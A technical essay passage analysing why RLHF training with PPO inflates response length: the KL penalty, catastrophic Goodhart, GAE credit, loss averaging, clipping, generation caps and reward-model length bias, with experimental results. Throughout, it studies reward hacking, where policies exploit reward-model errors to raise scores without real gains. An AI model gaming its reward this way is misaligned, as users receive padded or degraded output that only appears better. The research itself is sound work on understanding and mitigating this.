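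This no longer works if the tail falls exponentially. When a score above $x$ has probability $e^{-x}$, raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 to once in a thousand adds 1 point to the average and about 1 nat to the KL divergence. Using a higher threshold doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed for the same gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that for such light-tailed distributions, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain in average score, and the gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

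The theorem for language models requires that each token simply extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished response. Standard RLHF satisfies both conditions. If the heavy tail in the score comes from the error and the true value has a light tail, a policy can have a very high score and be no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that PPO finds them.

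They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the true value of the optimal policy without limit. Independence makes this plausible because $e^{R/\beta}$ then splits into one factor for the error and one for the true value, so favouring errors doesn't reduce the true value. But they acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. A reward model that overrates length violates it whenever length is also related to true value.

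"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests whether two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy or light tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points and added 13.35 nats of KL divergence. These results favour light tails, but the chat model's responses had at most 133 tokens, so they are weak evidence about scores for very long text.

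Length inflation can occur even when the scores have a light tail. If the chance of stopping is the same at every token and the score rises steadily with length, the scores have an exponential tail, which counts as light, but the average length has no finite optimum when β is below 0.54. The bell-shaped case has an even lighter tail, and responses still grow by 110 tokens at β = 0.12 with a spread of 50. Light tails keep a policy from gaining unlimited reward at almost no divergence, but it can still make ordinary responses two or three times as long.

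Length inflation requires a reward error that increases in a direction the model can move with little KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence. They also use answer length as an example of reward error. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favour length even beyond the point where it improves answers. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

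### The KL penalty as early stopping

The WebGPT results do not show whether raising the coefficient does anything that stopping training earlier would not. In one idealized case, the two are equivalent. Suppose training without a penalty changes the log-probability of each response at a rate equal to its score minus the model's current average score. After time $t$, the probability of each response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{tR}$. This is also the optimum of the penalized objective with $\beta = 1/t$, so stopping at time $t$ produces the same model as training to convergence with that coefficient. PPO may not follow this path, because all responses share one network, so an update for one response changes the probabilities of others.

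Gao and colleagues tested the comparison. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality and called its scores gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on this model's judgements and ran PPO against those. In one experiment, they varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the trained reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change it at any given KL divergence from the starting policy, so they likened the effect to early stopping. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

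The equivalence held only for the gold score. At the same KL divergence, penalized policies scored higher on the reward model they were trained on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that this implies the penalty led to a different policy, even if not a better one. One explanation is that the penalty discourages changes that add divergence without adding reward, so more of the remaining divergence raises the score. If adding length is among the ways to raise the score with the least divergence, a penalized model could write longer responses than an early-stopped one at the same KL divergence. The published curves show scores, not lengths, so they can't confirm this.

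Later work gives further reason to doubt that the two methods are interchangeable. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence during standard RLHF and finds a hook-shaped path, in which the divergence first rises too far and then falls as training converges. Ending training when the divergence reaches a target could therefore stop a run while the divergence is still rising, before the penalty has pulled the model back.

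*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed β with two ways of relaxing the penalty over successive rounds. One lowers the coefficient to β/2, β/3 and so on, while the other keeps β constant but replaces the reference model with the current policy after each round. If every round reached its optimum, both would produce the same policy, because each new reference model would lead to the probabilities being multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ again. In the experiments, lowering β worked better than fixing it, and replacing the reference model worked better still. The result therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on the optimum, which is another reason for caution about the lengths calculated above.

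*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. The study used direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. If PPO behaves similarly, a tighter KL limit could reduce how much a model changes overall while increasing the share of that change that affects length.

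## How PPO's updates and the generation cap affect length

PPO only approximately optimizes the penalized objective. Its credit assignment and the surrounding code can lower the probability of stopping even when longer responses earn no extra reward. Raising β does little to prevent this, and in one case makes it worse.

### Credit for the final score

GAE works from the value model's predictions. Let $V_t$ be the reward that the value model expects from token $t$ onwards. The surprise at a token is the reward it receives plus the change in the prediction:

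$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

A token's advantage determines whether PPO makes it more or less likely. It adds up the surprises from that token to the end of the response, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives a surprise 50 tokens later a weight of only 0.08.

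In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that this weighting makes length depend on the sign of the reward. They study models that solve mathematics problems and receive a single reward at the last token. Suppose the value model predicts zero everywhere, and a response will earn −0.5 whether it ends now or continues for 50 more tokens. An EOS token has an advantage of −0.5, while a token that continues the response has an advantage of only −0.04, so PPO discourages stopping far more than continuing. If the response will earn +0.5, the signs reverse and PPO favours stopping.

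Their theorem generalizes this. Let $R$ be the surprise at the last token, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest surprise before it. In the sum of all $T$ advantages, the final surprise has a weight of $1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{T-1}$, which approaches $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 when λ is 0.95. If the code averages the loss over the tokens of a response, the loss for a long response is proportional to

$$\frac{-R}{(1-\lambda)\,T}$$

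plus an error of at most $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ in either direction.

For $R=-0.5$, the main term of the loss is 0.10 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000. Because training minimizes the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when $R$ is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

That conclusion is less certain than the algebra. PPO calculates each update from responses it has already sampled, so it can't lower the loss by replacing a short response with a long one. It can only change the probabilities of the sampled tokens, so the EOS token example is a better guide to what happens. The error term can also outweigh the main term. At 1,000 tokens, its upper bound exceeds the main term once $\epsilon$ is above 0.0005.

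To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, so length made no difference to the reward. Responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they grew. The growth is good evidence that PPO can lengthen responses without a reward for length. The correlation with the loss is weaker evidence, because dividing by $T$ makes the loss smaller whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause.

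They also trained the model on eight problems that it could sometimes solve. Its average response on a standard mathematics test shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84 to 81 percent. This fits the other half of the theorem, but a simpler explanation is that the original model's correct answers on that test were much shorter than its incorrect ones (an average of 3,518 tokens against 11,519), so rewarding correctness would have favoured short responses under almost any algorithm.

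In a GRPO run on four unsolvable problems, responses instead became shorter, soon falling below 80 tokens. All the responses to a problem earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that responses shortened because shorter ones incurred smaller penalties. But at the start of training the model is identical to the reference model, so the penalty and its gradient are zero at every length, and something else must have changed the model first.

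### Why the argument carries over poorly to RLHF

The theorem assumes that the final surprise has the same sign as the reward. Fatemi and colleagues justify this by noting that their value model starts near zero and moves towards the true reward without overshooting it for long. In RLHF the score can take any value, and the surprise is positive only when the score exceeds the prediction. Once the value model predicts the average score well, about half of the surprises are negative, even if every score is positive.

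Huang and colleagues initialize the value model from the reward model, whose outputs partway through a response are almost always negative. If the value model predicts −2 just before the EOS token and the response scores 1, the score is 3 higher than predicted, so PPO reinforces stopping. A value model that lags behind rising scores has the same effect. By this argument, such a setup would shorten responses at first.

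The RLCD runs by Singhal and colleagues provide a rough check on whether the sign of the raw score alone determines if responses get longer or shorter. If it did, responses should have become shorter, because the SFT model's average score was 4.40, far above zero. Instead, PPO lengthened them from 59 tokens to 94. Either the value model had already adjusted to the scores or the reward for length outweighed the effect of their sign.

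A λ below 1 isn't necessary for length growth either. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models using PPO with λ = 1 and no KL penalty, and response length increased along with test scores. Fatemi and colleagues had expected λ = 1 to favour shorter responses, correct or not. Responses may have grown anyway because the extra length helped the models solve reasoning problems.

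GAE can also weaken the KL penalty's influence on a decision to continue. In the earlier example, the 50 tokens that followed the decision carried a total penalty of 0.1 points. With λ at 0.95, only about 35 percent of that penalty counts directly against the decision, and the rest counts only if the value model predicts it. A value model that starts as a copy of the reward model has been trained to predict scores but not KL penalties, so it may underestimate the penalty on later text until further training corrects it. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

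### Averaging the loss and rescaling the rewards

PPO's formula sums the loss over the tokens of a response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that five popular open-source PPO implementations instead divide this sum by the response's length. One is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, though their experiments date from 2023 and their version may have differed. The 2025 paper suggests that dividing by length was carried over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

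In PPO the division changes how strongly an update affects the EOS token. Take two responses that each end with a surprise of −0.5.

| Response length | Weight on the EOS token, summed loss | Weight on the EOS token, averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| 200 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0025 |

With averaging, when a response scores worse than expected, PPO discourages the early stop four times as strongly as the late one. When a response scores better than expected, PPO reinforces the early stop four times as strongly. These effects cancel if good and bad surprises are equally common at every length. But if the reward model favours length, short responses mostly score worse than expected and long ones mostly score better. Averaging then keeps most of the pressure against early stops and removes most of the reinforcement for late ones.

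Fatemi and colleagues object that dividing by length doesn't simply weaken a longer response's influence, because a longer response also has more terms in the sum. That is true of the response as a whole, but each response has only one EOS token, so the division does weaken that token's influence in longer responses.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tests the effect with GRPO, not PPO, and without a KL penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems with either standard GRPO or a version that removed the division by length. Responses grew longer in both cases as rewards rose. With standard GRPO, they kept growing after rewards began to rise more slowly, whereas the modified version limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter.

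The modified version also stopped dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares three ways of normalizing advantages in GRPO and finds no significant difference in length growth. That makes the division by length the more likely cause, but the evidence is limited because the training setups differed.

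A larger β can't correct for averaging over response length. Standard PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward, so the code divides the penalty's contribution to the update by the same length.

Reward whitening, another normalization step, can shorten responses. It subtracts the batch's mean reward from the reward at every token and divides the result by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues tested a version that then adds the mean back. Summaries became shorter, and an automated judge preferred them less often overall. At equal lengths, the models with and without whitening did about equally well.

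Huang and colleagues don't explain the shorter summaries, but their formula suggests a reason. If $m$ is the mean reward per token and $s$ the standard deviation, whitening turns a reward $r$ into

$$\frac{r-m}{s}+m \;=\; \frac{r}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

Whitening divides each token's reward by the standard deviation $s$, then subtracts $m/s$, where $m$ is the mean reward per token. The amount subtracted is the same for every token. Suppose every response has 30 tokens and earns 3 points at the end, with no KL penalty. Then $m$ is 0.1 and $s$ is about 0.54, so the division turns the score of 3 into about 5.6, and every token then loses about 0.19 points. If the code ignores positions after the EOS token, this subtraction adds a small, unintended penalty on length. The division doesn't change the balance between the score and the KL penalty because it applies to both, whereas the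 reward scaling that Singhal and colleagues tried divides only the score.

### Clipping and stale responses

PPO's clipping rule works on a ratio. For each sampled token, let $\rho$ be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With a clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximizes

$$\min\Big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}\Big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If the token has a negative advantage and its ratio has fallen below 0.8, the expression no longer changes with $\rho$, so the token contributes no gradient.

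PPO's clipping limit is relative, so small probabilities can shrink quickly. If every batch takes a stopping probability of 0.01 to the lower edge of the clipping range, a 20% cut each time, it falls to 0.0041 after four batches. With the same stopping probability at every token, the average response would grow from 100 tokens to 244. By comparison, Singhal and colleagues trained for 150 to 200 batches.

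The ratio can also move outside the clipping range. A single large step can carry it well below 0.8 before clipping takes effect, and clipping then removes the token's gradient but doesn't restore its probability. Updates for other tokens can push the ratio further, because all tokens share the same network. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch, and clipping does nothing on the first because every ratio is exactly 1.

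Clipping also applies only to the probability ratios of sampled tokens, and at most positions the sampled token isn't EOS. Suppose PPO reinforces the words that continued a response, and the stopping probability at those positions falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The probability of continuing rises from 0.99 to 0.995, so the ratio for the sampled words is about 1.005. The stopping probability has halved, perhaps within one batch, while the ratio remains far below the upper clipping limit of 1.2.

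A smaller clipping range still seems to help. In the search that also varied β, *ODIN* reports that a smaller range improved the best win scores at a given length by about 2.5 points when the reward-model score was not clipped. With reward clipping, the best range was harder to identify.

The same search varied how stale the training responses were. Each update used 32 responses, and each round of sampling produced 32, 64 or 256. When a round produced 32, every update used fresh responses, but when it produced 256, seven of the round's eight updates used responses from an earlier version of the model.

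Chen and colleagues found that staler data made long responses more likely and lowered win scores near the original length. They had expected stale responses to reduce reward hacking, since an older model would have had less time to learn the hacks. Fresh data gave the best win scores near the original length, even though clipping has no effect when every ratio is 1. The result doesn't identify the mechanism, and larger rounds also change how many prompts the model processes between updates. But it suggests that developers can limit length growth by sampling more often, without changing β.

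### The generation cap

A response that reaches the generation cap ends without an EOS token. PPO applies no KL penalty beyond that point, and the model isn't trained to end longer responses.

The cap therefore limits the penalty for never stopping. If the reference model has a constant stopping probability of 0.01 and there is no cap, the KL divergence grows indefinitely as the trained model's stopping probability approaches zero. With a cap of 156 tokens, a model that never stops has a log-ratio of 0.01005 at each position, or 1.57 nats in total. The penalty is then 0.063 points at β = 0.04 and 0.19 at β = 0.12.

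The possible gain is larger. Under the same cap, the reference model's responses would average 79 tokens, so running to the cap adds 77 on average. At the slope estimated for WebGPT, 0.0054 points per token, those tokens would add about 0.41 points if cut-off responses receive a normal score. Never stopping would then increase the reward net of the KL penalty at either coefficient.

Something like this may have happened in the WebGPT runs, which cut responses off at 156 tokens in training but allowed 256 in evaluation. The standard PPO model averaged 230 tokens in evaluation. If no answer exceeded 256 tokens, that average means at least 74 percent of the answers were longer than any response the model could have written in training.

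On this reading, PPO never computed a score or a KL penalty for the 74 tokens between 156 and 230, which make up more than half of the 130-token increase. The model may have learned not to stop within 156 tokens and then kept generating past that point when the limit rose. This is an inference from averages. Counting how many training responses reached the cap, and how many evaluation answers ended with an EOS token, would settle it. If it is right, β influenced that part of the growth only indirectly, through what the model learned about the first 156 tokens.

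Developers can also exclude long responses from the updates so that PPO doesn't reinforce them. Singhal and colleagues replaced responses above a length threshold with others chosen at random from the same batch. On WebGPT, responses then averaged 127 tokens and won 48 percent of comparisons with standard PPO, compared with 120 tokens and 45 percent when β was tripled. But the score was lower than with the tripled β (−0.13 against −0.06), and on Stack and RLCD the reward did not rise.

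### A fixed score for unfinished responses

The score an unfinished response receives determines whether hitting the cap is rewarded. The reward model was trained only on finished responses, so its score for a truncated one means little. Huang and colleagues describe a remedy they call the EOS trick. The code samples a fixed 53 tokens, discards everything after the first EOS token and, if there is none, replaces the reward-model score with −1. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, because the summaries from that team's released model always stay under 48 tokens and end properly.

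Such a rule can be far more effective than the KL penalty. At the optimum for β = 0.05, scoring one point less than another response divides a response's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Training therefore strongly favors finishing when a finished response would score above −1.

But the fixed score of −1 for a missing EOS token penalizes only responses that would have scored higher. In the example about unwelcome feelings for a friend, the PPO model's summary scored 2.87 and would lose 3.87 points without its EOS token, while the SFT model's summary scored −3.42 and would gain 2.42. Early in training, when many responses score below −1, the rule can therefore reward a model for failing to stop. Huang and colleagues' models still learned to end their summaries, presumably because scores soon rose. On WebGPT, where the SFT average was −0.45, a fixed score of −1 would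 have lowered a typical response's score by only about half a point.

The rule also acts only at the cap, so it doesn't reward the model for writing 25 tokens instead of 50. The PPO summaries were still generally longer than the SFT model's. To limit length with this rule, a developer has to set the cap close to the desired length, which is easier for one-sentence summaries than for open-ended answers.

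### Padding with the EOS token

Because of the coding fault described earlier, which uses the EOS token as padding, the SFT model never learns to stop generating text. PPO then uses that model as its reference model.

The KL penalty discourages stopping when the reference model rarely stops at the end of a complete summary. Suppose the reference model gives the EOS token a probability of 0.0001 at that point, and the trained model has learned to stop there half the time. Each time the trained model stops, the EOS token has a log-ratio of 8.5, which subtracts 0.43 points from the reward at β = 0.05. Tripling β raises the penalty to 1.28 points, which favours longer responses even more.

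PPO also has few chances to correct the fault, because it can only reinforce tokens that the model samples. If each response contains three places where it could reasonably end, the model would sample an EOS token at one of them only about once in every seven batches of 512 responses.

Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token and warn that the shared one could worsen the tendency of RLHF models to write too much. They don't compare models trained with and without the fault, so its contribution to published cases of length inflation is unknown. The fault is easy to check for, because an affected SFT model will run to the generation cap on most prompts before PPO has made any updates.

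## What measured KL and token probabilities show in training runs

If the derivations are right, a model can write much longer responses while its measured KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Published training runs fit this prediction only loosely. The papers report KL and length as separate curves, and nobody appears to have published how much of the KL in a PPO run came from stopping later and how much from different wording.

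### KL and length during training

In the standard runs by Singhal and colleagues, with β set to 0.04, the KL divergence usually fell in the second half of training. They attribute this to the penalty pulling the model back towards the SFT model after it had optimized for reward. They chose the number of training steps partly to leave time for this fall.

Their account of the curves doesn't mention length, but the final figures limit how far it could have fallen on WebGPT. The trained model averaged 230 tokens under an evaluation limit of 256. Cut off at 156 tokens, as in the training code, those answers would still average at least 140. (The minimum occurs if 90 percent of answers run to 256 tokens and the rest are empty.) The training average could never exceed 156, so it can have fallen by at most 16 tokens in the second half. This assumes that answers were of similar length in training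 and evaluation, although the prompts and sampling settings may have differed. If KL fell in this run as it usually did, the penalty drew the model back towards the reference model without bringing length close to its original level.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on Chinese data, and tracked KL, response length and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. Under plain PPO, the model eventually collapsed into fixed patterns, and its responses became longer and more predictable. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, training remained stable, and response quality improved significantly at almost zero KL divergence from the original model.

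The discussion of that run gives no KL values or lengths, and a KL of "almost zero" could still allow a large change in length. An average of 0.01 nats per token would look like zero on most plots, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 2 nats. In the simplest model of stopping, 2 nats is enough to make responses more than four times as long.

Zheng and colleagues report that early in training, response length changed in a similar way under every method they tried, including the KL penalty. They suggest that a bias in the reward model may be responsible. The similarity also fits the earlier calculation that the first increases in length add almost nothing to the KL.

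Their sample answers, from a later version of their method that also uses a KL penalty, change length in both directions. When asked how life originated, the SFT model wrote about 130 words. The RLHF model wrote about 200, introducing "some of the main ideas" and then listing three numbered theories. But when a user asked where to buy illegal drugs, the reply shrank from about 70 words to 60. These are selected examples, so they can't establish the average change in length.

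Responses can keep getting longer throughout training, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found in an RLHF run with GRPO. Qwen3-8B's average response length on one benchmark doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

Other training curves show the penalty limiting length more effectively. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that responses from PPO without a KL penalty approached the maximum generation length, while responses from PPO with the penalty were shorter. The paper attributes the difference to strict enforcement of the KL constraint. This agrees with the length-only runs, in which removing the penalty made responses longer on two of three datasets. The penalty can therefore prevent runaway length, but responses well below the maximum can still be longer than the SFT model's.

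### A large KL with short responses

KL can also be large when responses are short. Huang and colleagues plot the KL summed over each response, which reached about 50 and 85 nats in two runs with their 1-billion-parameter model. Since no response could exceed 53 tokens, these totals imply at least 0.94 and 1.6 nats per token. At β = 0.05, the penalties came to about 2.5 and 4.3 points, yet both runs achieved a higher reward even after subtracting them.

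Most of that divergence must have come from the wording of the summaries rather than their length. If every summary had a length that the SFT model produces at least once in a thousand attempts, the length part of the KL could not exceed 6.9 nats. The rest came from changes to the text itself, as the summaries show: the model had learned to run words together without spaces. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time.

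A KL total is therefore weak evidence of whether responses got longer or shorter. Published totals are also hard to compare, partly because studies estimate and average the KL in the different ways described earlier. The KL also depends on whether the code computes token probabilities before or after adjusting for sampling temperature. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes token probabilities from one pass to the next and makes the KL penalty unreliable.

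### Which tokens change

Comparing two models token by token gives a better idea of where they diverge. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a fine-tuned chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they checked how highly the base model ranked that token after the same preceding text.

For Llama-2-chat, 77.7 percent of tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. Lin and colleagues call the other 7.8 percent shifted. Many of these were stylistic, such as "However" or the openings of lists ("Here are some", "1."). Another was the start of "Remember", which led to a closing sentence of reminders. Tokens like these can commit a response to more text, and in the earlier calculations, lengthening a response this way added little KL.

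The KL divergence between the models also declined with position, and late in a response the base model gave the chat model's chosen token a probability close to 1. This supports the idea that text added to the end of a response can diverge very little from the base model. But only long responses contribute to the averages at late positions, so the decline may partly reflect differences between long and short responses.

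The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Llama-2-chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF, whereas the KL penalty measures divergence from the SFT model. Lin and colleagues also tested two models trained with SFT alone, and between 5 and 7 percent of tokens shifted in each of the three models. Much of the change they found in Llama-2-chat may therefore have happened before RLHF began.

Huang and colleagues applied the same method to their summaries and also found that most tokens were unshifted, with changes mainly at the beginning and the end. But their base model doesn't stop after a summary, so the change at the end largely reflects the model learning to stop. That change can't show whether PPO made stopping less likely than it was after SFT.

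Later studies compare models before and after reinforcement learning more directly, though mostly on mathematics and with rewards for correct answers. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same ranking method and found that GRPO left 95.1 percent of positions unshifted and shifted only 0.2 percent. SFT left 78.9 percent unshifted and shifted 5.5 percent.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by two methods, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats. Divergence was near zero at over 98 percent of token positions under SimpleRL, a relatively restrictive form of GRPO training, and at over 83 percent under DAPO, a related method with no KL penalty. Small changes at most positions are therefore not evidence that a KL penalty is keeping a model close to its starting point.

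The changes were highest at the start of responses, declined through the middle and rose modestly at the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the late rise to answer formatting and "termination behavior", but doesn't separate the two. In another experiment, the base model wrote most of each answer, with a small fraction of tokens inserted from the trained model. This progressively recovered the gain in accuracy, so a few token choices can determine how a whole response turns out.

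An answer's opening can have a similar effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models on answers to mathematics problems and found that the KL was small after the first few tokens. Training had raised the probability of one opening cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. If nothing else changed, those increases would add only 0.68 and 1.20 nats of KL. Yet starting the untrained model's answer with such a cue brought its accuracy close to the trained model's. This result concerns accuracy, but the opening in the earlier list example had the same kind of effect on length.

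Changes also tend to occur where the original model is uncertain. *Nudging* (2024) found this when comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions in three model families. On mathematics text, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the original model's uncertainty and how far reinforcement learning moved each token's log-probability. The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for half of the total change. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that uncertainty is highest at the start and end of responses.

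Together, these findings make it plausible that training changes when the model stops, since the model is often uncertain at points where a response could reasonably end. Changing the stopping decision at those points also adds relatively little KL. But none of the studies tested this for length in PPO-based RLHF.

The ranking method could miss a large change in how often the model stops. Suppose that at the end of each sentence, the reference model gives "The" a probability of 0.45 and the EOS token 0.40, and training changes these to 0.60 and 0.20. "The" is still the first choice, so the position counts as unshifted, but the average response has doubled from 2.5 sentences to 5. *Sparse but Critical* compares probabilities rather than ranks, so it would register this change. Its main analysis drops the least likely tokens first, so it could miss changes in very small stopping probabilities,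 though the study reports that its general findings held when it estimated the full distributions.

### Measuring the stopping probability directly

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) studies how a company that charges by the token could alter a model's input to make the output longer. It measures the probability of the EOS token at every position, averaged over each response and then across responses. The altered inputs sharply reduced this average, but stronger versions of the same alterations reduced it only slightly more.

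The study changes a model's input rather than its training, and its measure would need adapting for RLHF. If a model always ends its responses and samples from its unmodified probabilities, the stopping probabilities along a response add up to 1 on average. The mean stopping probability per position therefore tends to fall as responses get longer, whatever made them longer. For example, if a model had only learned to begin with a list, and its responses got longer as a result, the mean would fall even if its chance of stopping after any given text hadn't changed.

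A better test would run the PPO model and its SFT reference model over the same responses, sampled from the PPO model. At each position, let $q$ be the PPO model's stopping probability and $p$ the reference model's. The divergence at that position splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{words}}$$

The bracketed part comes from the decision to stop or continue. $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{words}}$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, given that the response continues. Summing each part over all positions and averaging over responses would give the share of the sequence KL that comes from the stopping decision.

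For example, suppose the two models assign these invented probabilities at the end of a sentence.

| Next token | Reference model | PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| "Additionally" | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The total divergence is 0.27 nats, of which 0.13 comes from stopping less often and 0.13 from preferring "Additionally" among the ways to continue.

When training makes stopping less likely, the log-ratios of the EOS tokens that the model samples are mostly negative, and the positive contribution to the KL comes from the tokens where the model continued, as in the earlier example of doubling a 100-token response. Averaging only the EOS log-ratios would therefore make later stopping appear to reduce the KL.

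The split also assigns "Additionally" to wording, even though the word tends to lengthen a response. To capture that effect, researchers could sample responses to each prompt from both models and estimate the KL divergence between the models' length distributions. They would need many samples, because the estimate would be unreliable for lengths that the SFT model rarely produces. They would also have to report how many responses reached the generation cap.

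Repeating these measurements at several checkpoints would show what happens when KL falls late in training. If the KL from wording shrinks while responses stay long, the penalty is pulling the wording back toward the reference model without shortening the responses. If the KL from stopping decisions is several nats, the simplest model of stopping underestimates how much KL longer responses add, and the reward for length must be large enough to outweigh the added penalty.

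## Experiments that change the reward and keep the KL penalty

If the KL penalty barely constrains length, response length should depend mainly on the reward. Responses should grow when the reward model scores longer ones higher, and stop growing or shrink when it doesn't. Most published experiments fit this prediction, at least in the direction of the change. They also show that it is hard to remove the effect of length from a reward without losing something useful.

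### Reward models that don't favour length

Singhal and colleagues used Anthropic's data to train one reward model on judgements of which responses were less harmful. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores tended to fall as length increased (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless. PPO with this reward alone didn't make responses longer. The responses eventually started to look strange, though, so the policy was probably exploiting other flaws in the reward.

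That experiment changed the task as well as the reward's relation to length. For a closer comparison, Singhal and colleagues kept their three datasets and altered the reward model's training data in three ways:

- Balancing discards pairs until each difference in length is equally common in both directions. For example, the preferred response is 20 tokens longer as often as it is 20 tokens shorter.
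- Augmentation adds 25 percent more pairs, in which a response to the prompt counts as better than a response to an unrelated prompt.
- Truncation keeps about half the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

The correlations in the table compare eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset (SFT length) | Reward model's data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Length after PPO | Win rate against standard PPO |
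|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (100) | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | Training failed | – |
| WebGPT | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack (203) | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack | Truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
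| RLCD (59) | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

All ten reward models with a positive correlation led to longer responses than the SFT model's. With balanced data on Stack, the correlation was slightly negative and responses became 55 tokens shorter. The KL penalty would have done little to prevent this, because in the simplest model of stopping, shortening responses by 27 percent adds only about 0.05 nats, or a penalty of 0.002 points at β = 0.04.

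The shorter Stack responses also won 57 percent of comparisons with standard PPO, even though the simulated annotators may favour longer ones. The 256-token limit probably cut off many of the standard model's answers, which could have counted against them. But the augmented model's answers were just as long and won 58 percent, so truncation didn't prevent a model from doing well.

On WebGPT, the reward model trained on length-balanced data predicted people's choices little better than chance, which left PPO almost nothing to learn from. On the original data, always picking the longer response would have been right 55.7 percent of the time, not far below the standard reward model's 61.5 percent.

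Response length followed the correlation less closely. On RLCD, augmentation reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet responses averaged 112 tokens instead of 94. The correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length, but the incentive to write more depends on how steeply it rises, relative to β. A reward model with a weaker correlation can still have a steeper slope if its scores vary more.

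### Why balanced data can still teach a preference for length

Balancing lowered the correlation on RLCD only from 0.67 to 0.62. To find out why reward models pick up length so readily, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five epochs (passes through the data) and tracked the confidence on each pair, defined as the preferred response's score minus the other's. Large positive values are confident correct predictions, and large negative values are confident mistakes.

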